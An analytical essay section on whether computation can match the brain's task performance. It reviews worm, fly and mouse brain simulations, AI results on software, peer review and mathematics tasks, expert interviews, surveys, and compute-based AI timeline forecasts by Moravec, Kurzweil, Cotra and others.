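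The wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or quickly one affects another, which a modeller also needs to know. When researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the response across more than 23,000 pairs, the signals often differed from what the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules of this kind, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation includes them. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), which runs a worm model on a brain-inspired chip, still lists incomplete biological data among the main barriers to neural simulation.

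The worm therefore clearly shows how hard it can be to find the right model of even a very small nervous system. Decades of work have not been enough, although nothing in these results suggests that the worm's neurons do something arithmetic can't capture.

#### A fly brain that predicts experiments

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons, but researchers have had more success in predicting some of its behaviour. In 2024 Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons joined by about 50 million synapses. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, like the one worked through earlier, with a second variable, g, for synaptic input:

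dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

A spike arriving through one excitatory synapse adds 0.275 millivolts to the neuron's synaptic input, g, and a spike through an inhibitory synapse subtracts the same amount. Because g fades faster than the neuron's voltage, v, can respond, a spike through a single excitatory synapse raises v by at most 0.043 millivolts. The firing threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting neuron needs about 160 excitatory synapses active at once to fire.

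Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, which they set to 0.275 millivolts. The other values came from the connectome, from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, and from earlier measurements. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds and 10 FLOPs per neuron per step, updating the neurons would take about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what one graphics processor can do.

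When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated fly's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts its proboscis, or feeding tube, fired. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs after they shuffled the connection strengths. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

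Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 percent were correct. That figure overstates the model's skill, because most neurons have no effect on the proboscis. In the experiment with 106 types, always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the model. Excluding that experiment, the model's accuracy was 84 percent. Better evidence for the model is its correct prediction that a group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, since researchers had thought those neurons attracted flies.

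The model wrongly predicted that one inhibitory cell type would have no effect on feeding. Its simulated neurons do not fire until something activates them, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input changes nothing. The model also failed on a cell type that probably works through neuropeptides. It does not include hunger, learning or hormones, and Shiu and colleagues did not expect its firing rates to be accurate.

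#### Giving the simulated fly a body

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Its chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, disputed the claim and called for agreed standards for what counts as success.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a system in which the model by Shiu and colleagues exchanges information with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon uses only a handful, and its engineers chose what each one does. The simulated brain can trigger walking, but separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn its commands into leg movements. The company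 acknowledges that its results do not prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

Two weeks later, another group showed that convincing movement can be misleading. They made a simulated fly body walk using a network based on the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, as The Transmitter reports in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for using them, and the skill must have come from the part of the system that the researchers trained. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's own wiring into a controller for its body, which raises the same question of whether the movement comes from the wiring or the training.

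One way to avoid the problem is to use an untrained model. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) does this with 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of a female fly, keeping every setting from the earlier brain model. The nerve cord matters because it contains the circuits that move the legs and wings.

Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *The cyborg fly*, simulating the whole central nervous systems of a female and a male fly, with about 160,000 neurons each. He labelled every part he had to engineer and compared the real wiring with shuffled versions.

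| Behaviour | What the wiring produced |
|---|---|
| Extending the proboscis to sugar | Worked in all five runs for each fly |
| Resisting a push on a leg joint | Worked in both, though in only one direction in the female |
| Rhythmic activity in the leg circuits | Appeared in both, but only when firing rates replaced individual spikes |
| Signalling take-off when a dark disc approaches | Worked reliably in the male, with an added detector to read the signal; never in the female |
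| Standing, walking on six legs, stable flight | Failed in both |

The leg reflex persisted when Muñoz Arias replaced the fly's muscles with electric motors or artificial muscles. It appeared in all 20 versions of the male's body and 19 of 20 versions of the female's, so it does not depend on the details of the muscles. For walking, he had to add an engineered controller, which the simulated brain could start, steer and reverse.

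He also rebuilt another group's simulated fly, which had appeared to use its wiring to navigate by smell. He found that a hand-written rule did the navigating, and that the simulated nervous system supplied it with only one number. Some failures, however, reflect missing data. The female steered in response to movement in only one direction, probably because researchers have not yet identified most of the cell types in her left eye.

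These models give some support to the premise that equations can describe what neurons contribute to behaviour. Very simple equations, with almost no fitting, reproduce several reflexes of a real fly, but not yet the coordination it needs to walk.

#### Ten million neurons of mouse cortex

The largest detailed simulation of a mammal's brain so far reproduces no behaviour. In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and their colleagues presented a model of the whole mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It represents each neuron as a branching tree of compartments with their own voltages and ion flows. The team, from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle (University of Electro-Communications, 2025), ran the model on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that has 158,976 processing nodes according to the biotechnology magazine GEN.

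One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute, as Liarokapis (2025), in *Simulation of How Brain Works*, reports. Fugaku has reached about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in a standard test. Even if the simulation had used the whole machine at that speed, which is unlikely, it would have needed no more than

32 × 4.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs per simulated second

or about 1.6 × 10¹² for each neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of the entire mouse brain with much simpler neurons would need only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, along with one to two terabytes of memory. The amount of detail can therefore make a far greater difference to the computation than the size of the brain.

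The simulated cortex was in a resting state, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. It had no body and no task. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project, told the news site GeekWire that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He called the result a test of technical feasibility and thought simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain were now within reach.

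Modellers have to infer most of the connections in a mouse brain from statistics, because the largest piece that anyone has mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the whole. Other groups have run networks of simplified neurons approaching the size of a human brain, also to test hardware. None of these simulations shows that a computer can do what a mouse or a person does, since a machine can calculate billions of voltages every second and still produce nothing useful if the connections are wrong.

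### AI systems on Carlsmith's three tasks

If an AI system can perform a task, then some finite amount of arithmetic is enough for that task, whether or not the system resembles a brain. AI systems have come close to meeting Carlsmith's conditions on some of his three example tasks, though no published test matches those conditions exactly.

#### Software

Carlsmith's software task is to solve a complex problem described in English within an hour. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, does a similar test by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and recording how often an AI system completes each one. Systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR defines a system's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. In March 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of about an hour, or about 15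 minutes for an 80 percent success rate. Newer models can do much longer tasks.

The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, so it does not show whether the machine met a deadline, but programming contests do. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, and a program counted only if it passed every hidden test. Google DeepMind's system solved 10 problems within the time limit, a gold-medal performance. OpenAI's system solved all 12, one more than the best human team.

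Contest problems are difficult but short and precisely stated. Professional software also has to fit into a large existing program and remain easy to change, which hidden tests do not check. METR's tasks are closer to ordinary work, but most of them also have answers that a computer can score. Together, the results are strong evidence that arithmetic is enough for Carlsmith's software task, which, as he stated it, requires only code that solves the problem.

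#### Peer review

The evidence on peer review is weaker, mainly because people disagree about what makes a review good. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (2024), Weixin Liang and his colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, review about 3,000 papers from *Nature* and related journals, then compared its comments with those of the journals' reviewers. On average, about 31 percent of GPT-4's points matched those of a given human reviewer, compared with about 29 percent between two human reviewers.

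In the same study, 308 researchers read GPT-4's comments on their own papers. More than half found the comments helpful, and about four in five thought them more useful than comments from at least some human reviewers. But two reviewers can raise the same obvious points and both miss a fatal flaw. Liang and his colleagues also found that GPT-4's criticism was often vague and that it struggled to examine a study's methods in depth.

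Much stronger models now exist, and some conferences use them to help review papers. For its 2026 meeting, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added a machine-written review to papers in the first round, but left scores and decisions to people. This shows that the organisers thought such reviews might be useful, but it doesn't show that they were as good as an average reviewer's. To test Carlsmith's task properly, editors would have to judge human and machine reviews of new papers without knowing which were which, and later check whether the reviewers had found the real errors.

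#### Putnam problems

Mathematics is easier to judge. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and mathematicians marked them. But the problems had been public for almost a year, and Carlsmith specified newly written ones.

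Seed-Prover 1.5, from ByteDance, solved 11 of the 12 new problems in the next contest, in December 2025, within nine hours. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Carlsmith asked for a perfect score in six hours, so neither result quite meets his condition. But they fall short by only a few points or a few hours, which a faster machine or a modest improvement could make up, so they don't show an inability to do the mathematics.

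#### The computing used

Companies seldom publish how much computation their best models use, but DeepSeek gives enough detail for a rough estimate. DeepSeekMath-V2 belongs to a family of models that began with DeepSeek-V3. These models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and use about 37 billion of their adjustable numbers, or parameters, for each token. Producing a token takes roughly two FLOPs per parameter, and training takes about six:

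- use: 2 × 37 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token;
- training: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

The training figure covers DeepSeek-V3's initial training and leaves out the later stages that produced DeepSeekMath-V2. A computer running at Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 100 years for the initial training.

Using the trained model takes far less computation. A long attempt at a problem might run to 100,000 tokens and require about 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. The same computer could do this in seven or eight seconds, and could make almost 3,000 such attempts in six hours. DeepSeek's system generated many proofs for each problem and checked them repeatedly, so its record score may have taken considerably more computation than this. Even so, the estimate suggests that computers within Carlsmith's range can produce a great deal of advanced mathematics once the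 model has been trained.

#### A proof beyond the three tasks

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

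Human mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the result goes well beyond what the replication claim requires. It also counters the suspicion that AI systems do well in mathematics only by recalling solutions from their training data, since there was no solution to recall. But Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof is evidence of what a mathematician and an AI system can do together, with Claude contributing most towards the end.

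The proof makes it harder to name any actual mathematics that people can do and machines cannot, though it does not refute Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem.

### Where AI systems still fail

The same systems make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

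The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single attempt, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly. When they had to be right on repeated attempts at every variant in a group, they averaged 85.8 percent. The weakest models did far worse, and across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best and reliable performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

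These figures overstate how often AI systems fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five earlier models had already answered incorrectly. Inconsistency is still a serious weakness for anyone relying on such a system. If a system gets each step of a 20-step job right 97 percent of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete the job without an error only about 54 percent of the time.

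For the replication claim, though, inconsistency matters much less than inability. The five best models succeeded on at least one attempt in every group of questions, so the computation they used was sometimes enough. A person who can solve a type of problem but makes careless mistakes may need a better way to check their work, and the same could be true of a machine.

Most of the remaining errors involve vision. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73 percent of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern in 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. About 53 percent were errors in seeing what was in the picture, 41 percent in inferring something it did not directly show, and only 5 percent in abstract reasoning.

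*HumanSightBench* (2026) gave 2,876 visual questions to eight models, three times each, and 16 percent of the questions received no correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model added later, came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but was behind another model in others, such as perceiving colour.

Such failures are limited evidence that arithmetic can't do what human vision does, because the replication claim is that some program would succeed, and a failed test rules out only the programs tested. Eight failures are stronger evidence than one if the eight systems are very different, but today's leading models have similar designs and learn from similar data. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* reports that when five or more models failed the same task, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason. This hints that the similarity matters, because the shared reason could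 be a gap in their training as easily as a limit on computation. A failure would be stronger evidence if it persisted across quite different designs, with more computation and better data, and if someone could also explain why no program would do better.

People make systematic errors in vision too. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and AI models how a scene would look after something in it moved. On questions about relations, such as which of two objects is closer, people were right 87.2 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.2 percent. On questions that involve judging distances against a threshold, people scored 71.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 85.6 percent. People and models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is approximate. When the movement changed which object was nearer, people were right 54 percent of the time, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct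 before the movement.

People and these models make different errors, which suggests that they solve visual problems in different ways. Researchers could not have inferred this from correct answers alone, because different processes can produce the same answer. Different errors do not prove that the mechanisms differ, however, since two copies of the same network can make different mistakes after different training. To find out how the brain sees or reasons, researchers have to examine the brain, as they did in the fly experiments by activating particular neurons and watching what the animal did next.

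## How experts and forecasters have treated the distinction

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, mostly in 2019, about how much computation it would take to match the brain's task performance. He thanks 33 outside experts by name, 25 in neuroscience and eight in other fields, including the physicist Jess Riedel. Open Philanthropy published notes on many of the conversations after the experts had approved them. Three of the organisation's technical advisers also helped. One of them, Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, had suggested some of the arguments that led to the study.

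These experts are not a representative sample. They had to know something relevant and be willing to discuss it, and some came through recommendations or professional contacts. Carlsmith suspected that this favoured people who expect low compute requirements. A neuroscientist who thinks the question is misguided also has little reason to accept an invitation to discuss it. Carlsmith gave weight to experts' intuitions and to some factual claims he had not checked, and he listed a more representative survey as a project for someone else.

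The replication claim was also a starting assumption of the conversations. Open Philanthropy's notes describe the topic as the computational power "sufficient to match human-level task performance", which assumes that some amount is sufficient. Experts could have disagreed, but they didn't have to take a position. The interviews are therefore evidence about how large F is, and only indirectly about whether it exists. Carlsmith says that scientists widely share the assumption, but he cites no poll.

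Eric Jonas, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, gave no credence to dualism and did not take seriously the idea that quantum dynamics matter to the brain's computation, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019* (2019). He thus rejected two common reasons for denying the replication claim, though he did not explicitly endorse it.

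### Simple neurons or full biology

Carlsmith had the impression that experts' answers depended heavily on their starting assumptions. Some began with simple neuron models that have had some success, and asked whether there was a strong reason to add anything. His example is Markus Meister, a retina researcher, who granted that the brain might in theory rely on complex chemical computations in protein circuits but did not start from that assumption.

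Other experts began with the brain's full biological complexity and asked whether there was a strong reason to leave anything out. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation, said that nobody yet knows how much simplification is possible, so it is safer to plan for the worst case. He also told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour.

For many brain processes, nobody has shown whether a model must include them to match human performance. Someone who starts from simple models leaves such a process out, while someone who starts from biology includes it. People who agree about every experiment can therefore arrive at very different estimates of the computation required.

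Carlsmith replies that neuroscientists have good reason to keep looking for details that matter, but a forecaster has to estimate now what they will find. He argues that a high requirement is not the best guess just because it can't be ruled out. This is fair, but the success of simple models is also limited evidence. Shaul Druckmann, another of the neuroscientists, noted that many experiments only require animals to choose between two options. A model that accounts for such choices might fail on harder tasks.

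Blake Richards gave one of the lower estimates. He thought it reasonable to allow about one FLOP, or slightly more, for each spike through a synapse, and about ten times as much for learning. Richards has also argued that the brain is literally a computer, but his estimate does not depend on that view. Someone who rejects it could accept the same figure as the amount of computation a good enough model would need.

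### Whether there is one right description

Two of the experts, Rosa Cao and Chris Eliasmith, hold posts in philosophy. Both denied that there is one privileged account of how the brain computes. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019*, Cao said that many different models could reproduce different parts of the brain's behaviour, each within some margin of error and in some circumstances. To find out which biological processes matter, a modeller must first specify which outputs should follow from which inputs, and how those outputs must be produced. Cao also thought neuroscientists are not clear enough about what they mean when they say the brain computes.

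Eliasmith, who directs a centre for theoretical neuroscience at the University of Waterloo, told Carlsmith that no single model is *the* model of how the brain performs tasks, because the appropriate model depends on exactly what someone wants to know. This view supports Carlsmith's choice to estimate how much computation would be enough for stated tasks, rather than a single number of operations that the brain performs.

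Cao also explained why a faithful simulation might take so much computation. Designers shield the voltages in a digital chip from physical disturbances, whereas the brain makes use of its own biochemistry. That biochemistry is already present in the brain, but simulating it can take a lot of computation. Attempts to model the behaviour of even a single-celled bacterium, *E. coli*, had failed despite a great deal of effort and computing power.

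But Cao thought that a model containing only the processes that matter to some set of cognitive tasks might not take much computation to run. Nobody has a principled way to identify those processes, so her doubts are mainly about finding the right model.

### Experts who stressed complexity

Eve Marder, a neuroscientist known for her work on small neural circuits, similarly said that researchers cannot tell which details of a circuit matter for a model until they understand what the circuit does, and that they lack this understanding for most of the brain. She also warned against studying fast and slow changes separately, because the two interact in the brain. Researchers often separate them because their experiments and computers are limited. Carlsmith's estimate adds no computation for most slow signals, so her warning is a reason to treat it with caution.

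Konrad Kording, of the University of Pennsylvania, thought that Carlsmith should estimate the computation needed for learning from changes in ion channels rather than in synapses, which would give a higher figure. He said that neuroscientists give little attention to such changes because current techniques measure them very badly. If so, the lack of evidence for this kind of learning is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

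Kording was also unimpressed by how well simple models fit the data. A simple model can account for about 30 percent of the variation in activity in the primary visual cortex, but he said a trivial fact about a computer could account for half the variation in the activity of its transistors. A partial fit may therefore reveal very little about how a system works.

Jonas expected any estimate to have error bars of about ten orders of magnitude, running from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s if centred on 10¹⁵. He thought computation in dendrites alone might add between one and five orders of magnitude to a simple neuron model, and molecular storage of information, perhaps in DNA, could add several more. Discoveries about cells over the previous 20 years had raised the amount he thought a single cell might compute by multiple orders of magnitude.

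Jonas also mentioned reasons why less computation might be enough. Simplified models of dendrites may turn out to be adequate, and a piece of cortex may have far more computing capacity than its task requires. He considered FLOP/s an imperfect measure in general but "a fine metric" for this purpose, because other uncertainties are so much larger. He had doubts about how many FLOP/s it would take to match the brain's task performance, but he did not object to expressing the requirement that way.

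### Two questions behind one number

Carlsmith initially expected to find an agreed meaning for statements about the brain's FLOP/s. He concluded that there probably isn't one, and that people switch between several meanings without noticing.

His own figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is easy to misread in this way, because it answers two questions. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the brain's task performance by any method. It is also roughly his median for a model that must have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain. For that more brain-like model, he gives these probabilities:

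| FLOP/s required | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 10¹³ | about 15% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | about 30% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | about 30% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | about 20% |
| More than 10²¹ | about 5% |

A system that does not have to resemble the brain might need much less computation. Paul Christiano, another of the technical advisers, thought the difference might be small for some tasks. He expected that the brain performs at least some tasks almost as efficiently as possible, using most of its resources. If he is right, a good estimate of the brain's computation would also be close to the minimum needed for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

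### What surveys have asked

The best-known surveys do not include direct questions about the distinction. The earliest is an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation in Oxford. Participants considered how much detail an emulation would need, which presupposes that some level of detail would be enough. The consensus seemed to lie somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and a model that includes the cell's metabolism. As Carlsmith points out, the people who attend such a workshop are a highly selected group.

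Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and his colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What Are Memories Made Of?* (2025). About 70 percent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The median respondent gave about a 40 percent chance that someone could, in theory, create a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. The median predicted dates for emulation were around 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for mice and 2125 for humans.

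The 40 percent estimate concerns a preserved brain, which is a static object. A neuroscientist might doubt that it keeps all the necessary information and still believe that a program with the right information would work, so the estimate is not the probability that arithmetic can match a brain. The dates are slightly better evidence. A median of 2125 means about half the respondents expected human emulation within roughly a century, and an emulation running on digital hardware would satisfy the replication claim. Respondents who gave later dates might still think emulation is possible in principle.

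AI researchers have answered a question closer to task performance. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047.

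This question covers more than the replication claim, because the machines must be cheap and physical tasks also need bodies. A researcher can accept that enough arithmetic could match the brain and still give a late date because robots are expensive or the software is hard to find. Someone who expects digital machines to do every task by 2047 must accept the replication claim, but need not believe that the brain computes.

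The wording of the question greatly affected the answers. Grace and her colleagues asked when every *occupation* could be fully automated, and the combined forecast did not reach a 50 percent chance until 2116, 69 years later than for every *task*. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates are hard to reconcile. If respondents react this strongly to this change in wording, their answers are poor evidence on a finer distinction that nobody asked them to draw.

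| Survey | What respondents considered | What the answers bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop poll, 2007 | The detail an emulation needs | Brain-likeness, assuming emulation is possible |
| Neuroscientists, 2025 | Whether a preserved brain's structure is enough, and when emulation will arrive | What information a model needs, and findability |
| AI researchers, 2023 | When machines will do every task better and more cheaply | Findability and cost, and indirectly the replication claim |

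A direct test would be to ask the same people whether any digital computer could in principle match the brain's task performance, and whether the brain itself computes in some stated sense. Their answers would show how many accept one claim and reject the other.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Forecasters in the 1980s and 1990s estimated the brain's computing power so that they could compare it with the trend in computer hardware. They plotted how much computing a given sum of money would buy each year, extended the line, and looked for the year in which it crossed their estimate. Moravec predicted in 1998 that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted machines with human-level intelligence by 2029.

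Carlsmith quotes Moravec asking when machines would be "powerful enough to approximate the human intellect", which is a question about performance. But Kurzweil treated the brain's activity as calculation when he wrote in 1999 that each connection between neurons was "capable of a simultaneous calculation". The engineer Carver Mead had gone further in 1990, writing that the brain "accomplishes" about 10¹⁶ complex operations per second.

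A forecaster who takes 10¹⁴ as the number of calculations the brain performs gets the same year for when hardware will reach that figure as one who takes it as enough to match the brain's task performance. But the year means something different in each case. On the second reading, the hardware could run a suitable program from then on, but someone still has to find that program.

Kurzweil and Moravec both knew that hardware was not enough. Kurzweil gave a chapter of his 2005 book to software, and Moravec argued that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI", so software would follow once machines were fast enough. Moravec was about right on the hardware trend. By 2020 a single $10,000 processor, the V100, roughly matched his figure for the brain, if one calculation counts as one FLOP. But no system at that time could do everything people do, so reaching his estimate did not immediately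 produce matching software.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to include the difficulty of finding the software. In her draft report on AI timelines (2020), she estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative AI system, one with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and then when someone would be able and willing to pay for that much computation.

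She used several biological quantities, or anchors, as guides. The simplest treats a person's early life as a training run. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, gives

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOPs

At the other extreme, she estimated the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors over the course of evolution at about 10⁴¹ FLOPs. She gave most weight to anchors in between, for which she assumed a neural network that uses about as much computation as a brain when it runs, and estimated how much training it would need from the behaviour of existing networks. She allowed ten times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for running such a network, since human designs might be less efficient than evolved ones. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

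The brain estimate affects the forecast date more here than in Moravec's method. If training data must grow in proportion to network size, a network ten times larger needs ten times as many examples and ten times as much computation per example, so training it takes 100 times as much computation. If affordable computation grew tenfold every four years, a tenfold error in the brain estimate would move the date by eight years.

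Cotra's method assumes that the systems people actually build will need an amount of computation related to estimates based on the brain. This does not require the brain to perform any FLOPs, but it goes beyond the replication claim, because an amount of computation that is enough for ideal software may not be enough for the systems people build. For example, DeepSeek-V3's initial training used about three times as much computation as the lifetime anchor estimates, but it did not produce a system that can do every human task. Cotra gave that anchor little weight.

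### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked this use of biology in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He objected mainly that brains and AI systems use resources differently, so the amount of a resource a brain uses is no guide to the amount an AI system will need. For example, the brain's use of 20 watts does not imply that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw that much power.

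Yudkowsky thought the computation required to match the brain depends on what researchers know about building AI, though he did not deny that computers could do it. Researchers may need vastly more computation than estimates based on the brain suggest if their methods are poor, or much less if their methods are good. The date when computers match the brain therefore depends on when researchers discover particular methods, which no one can learn by measuring the brain.

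The objection is strong against forecasters who assume that the first successful system will use as much computation as the brain. To defend that assumption, they must argue that engineers will either copy the brain closely or be roughly as good as evolution at designing such systems. The objection is weaker when the estimates are used only to set rough bounds on the date. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's framework was more useful for this than for picking a particular year. For instance, if even the computation used by all of evolution becomes affordable this century, it is harder to be confident that such AI is much further off.

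Even such a bound depends on whether people can find the right program. Enough computation to repeat evolution would not help people who did not know what environment to simulate or what to select for. The 20-watt example is somewhat unfair, because computation limits what a program can do far more directly than electrical power does. More computation has repeatedly made AI systems better, though this evidence comes from AI research rather than from measurements of the brain.

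### How later papers use the estimate

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) describe the brain as something "which we estimate to perform 1e20–1e21 FLOPS" (10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s). This wording treats the brain as a computer, but they do not assume that a machine would need the same amount of computation. They give an 80 percent probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need an amount within four orders of magnitude of their brain estimate.

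Their cost estimate depends heavily on how much computation they attribute to the brain. They judge current hardware to be about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and expect it to improve by no more than about two within 15 years, which leaves a gap of three. A machine could then match the brain's cost only if it needed 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly 1,000 times less computation than they attribute to the brain. They put the chance of AGI running for less than $25 an hour by 2043 at 16 percent. If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough and people can find the software, the cost gap disappears.

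The effect on their overall forecast is smaller. They multiply ten probabilities to reach 0.4 percent, so making the cost step certain would raise the result to

0.4% ÷ 0.16 = 2.5%

They also give a 46 percent chance that industry could build enough chips and power plants. If that were certain too, their forecast would rise to about 5.4 percent. Transformative AGI by 2043 would still be unlikely if their other probabilities were right.

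The way these forecasters spread their uncertainty matters more than their use of the word "perform". They allow for systems that need far more computation than the brain as well as far less, partly because early versions of a technology tend to be crude. That is sensible when forecasting what people will build. But an amount of computation that is enough with the right software is an upper limit on what is needed in principle, so any uncertainty about the minimum lies below it. Readers who don't know which kind of number they have could easily place the uncertainty on the wrong side of it.

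*GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, depends less on any description of the brain. It links the computation available for training and running AI to the share of work tasks that AI can do, an approach Epoch AI traces to Moravec and Cotra. It expresses part of the gain from automation as an increase in "digital worker" equivalents, a measure of work done that would make sense even if brains did no computing. Whatever users think about how brains work, the forecast depends on the requirements they set for full automation, and someone who distrusts brain estimates can enter a different figure.

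*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* says that its "brain-equivalents" are only a yardstick, yet it also refers to "the brain's own processing rate". This inconsistency does not affect its main results. The paper multiplies a civilisation's power supply by the efficiency of its computers, then divides by 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to express the result in brains. If humanity used all its present energy for computing, it could run about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or two billion brain-equivalents. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the count would be 20 billion, but the amount of computing would be the same.

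The wording does affect its conclusion about energy efficiency. It divides the brain estimate by 20 watts and finds the brain roughly 30 to 3,000 times as energy-efficient as current AI hardware. This treats the estimate as a measure of the computation the brain does. If a better program could match the brain's task performance with a tenth of the FLOP/s, the calculated advantage would shrink tenfold, even though neither the brain nor the hardware had changed.

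*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* warns that counting basic operations is useful only if we have some sense of what the numbers mean. It defines digital minds by observable traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, and forecasts their number in two ways. One method estimates demand for products such as virtual companions and assistants, which doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computation. The other divides the estimated supply of computing by the amount each digital mind needs, so a tenfold higher requirement means a tenfold lower count. The report expects demand to be the tighter limit in most cases, so even a large error in the brain estimate might not change its main forecast.
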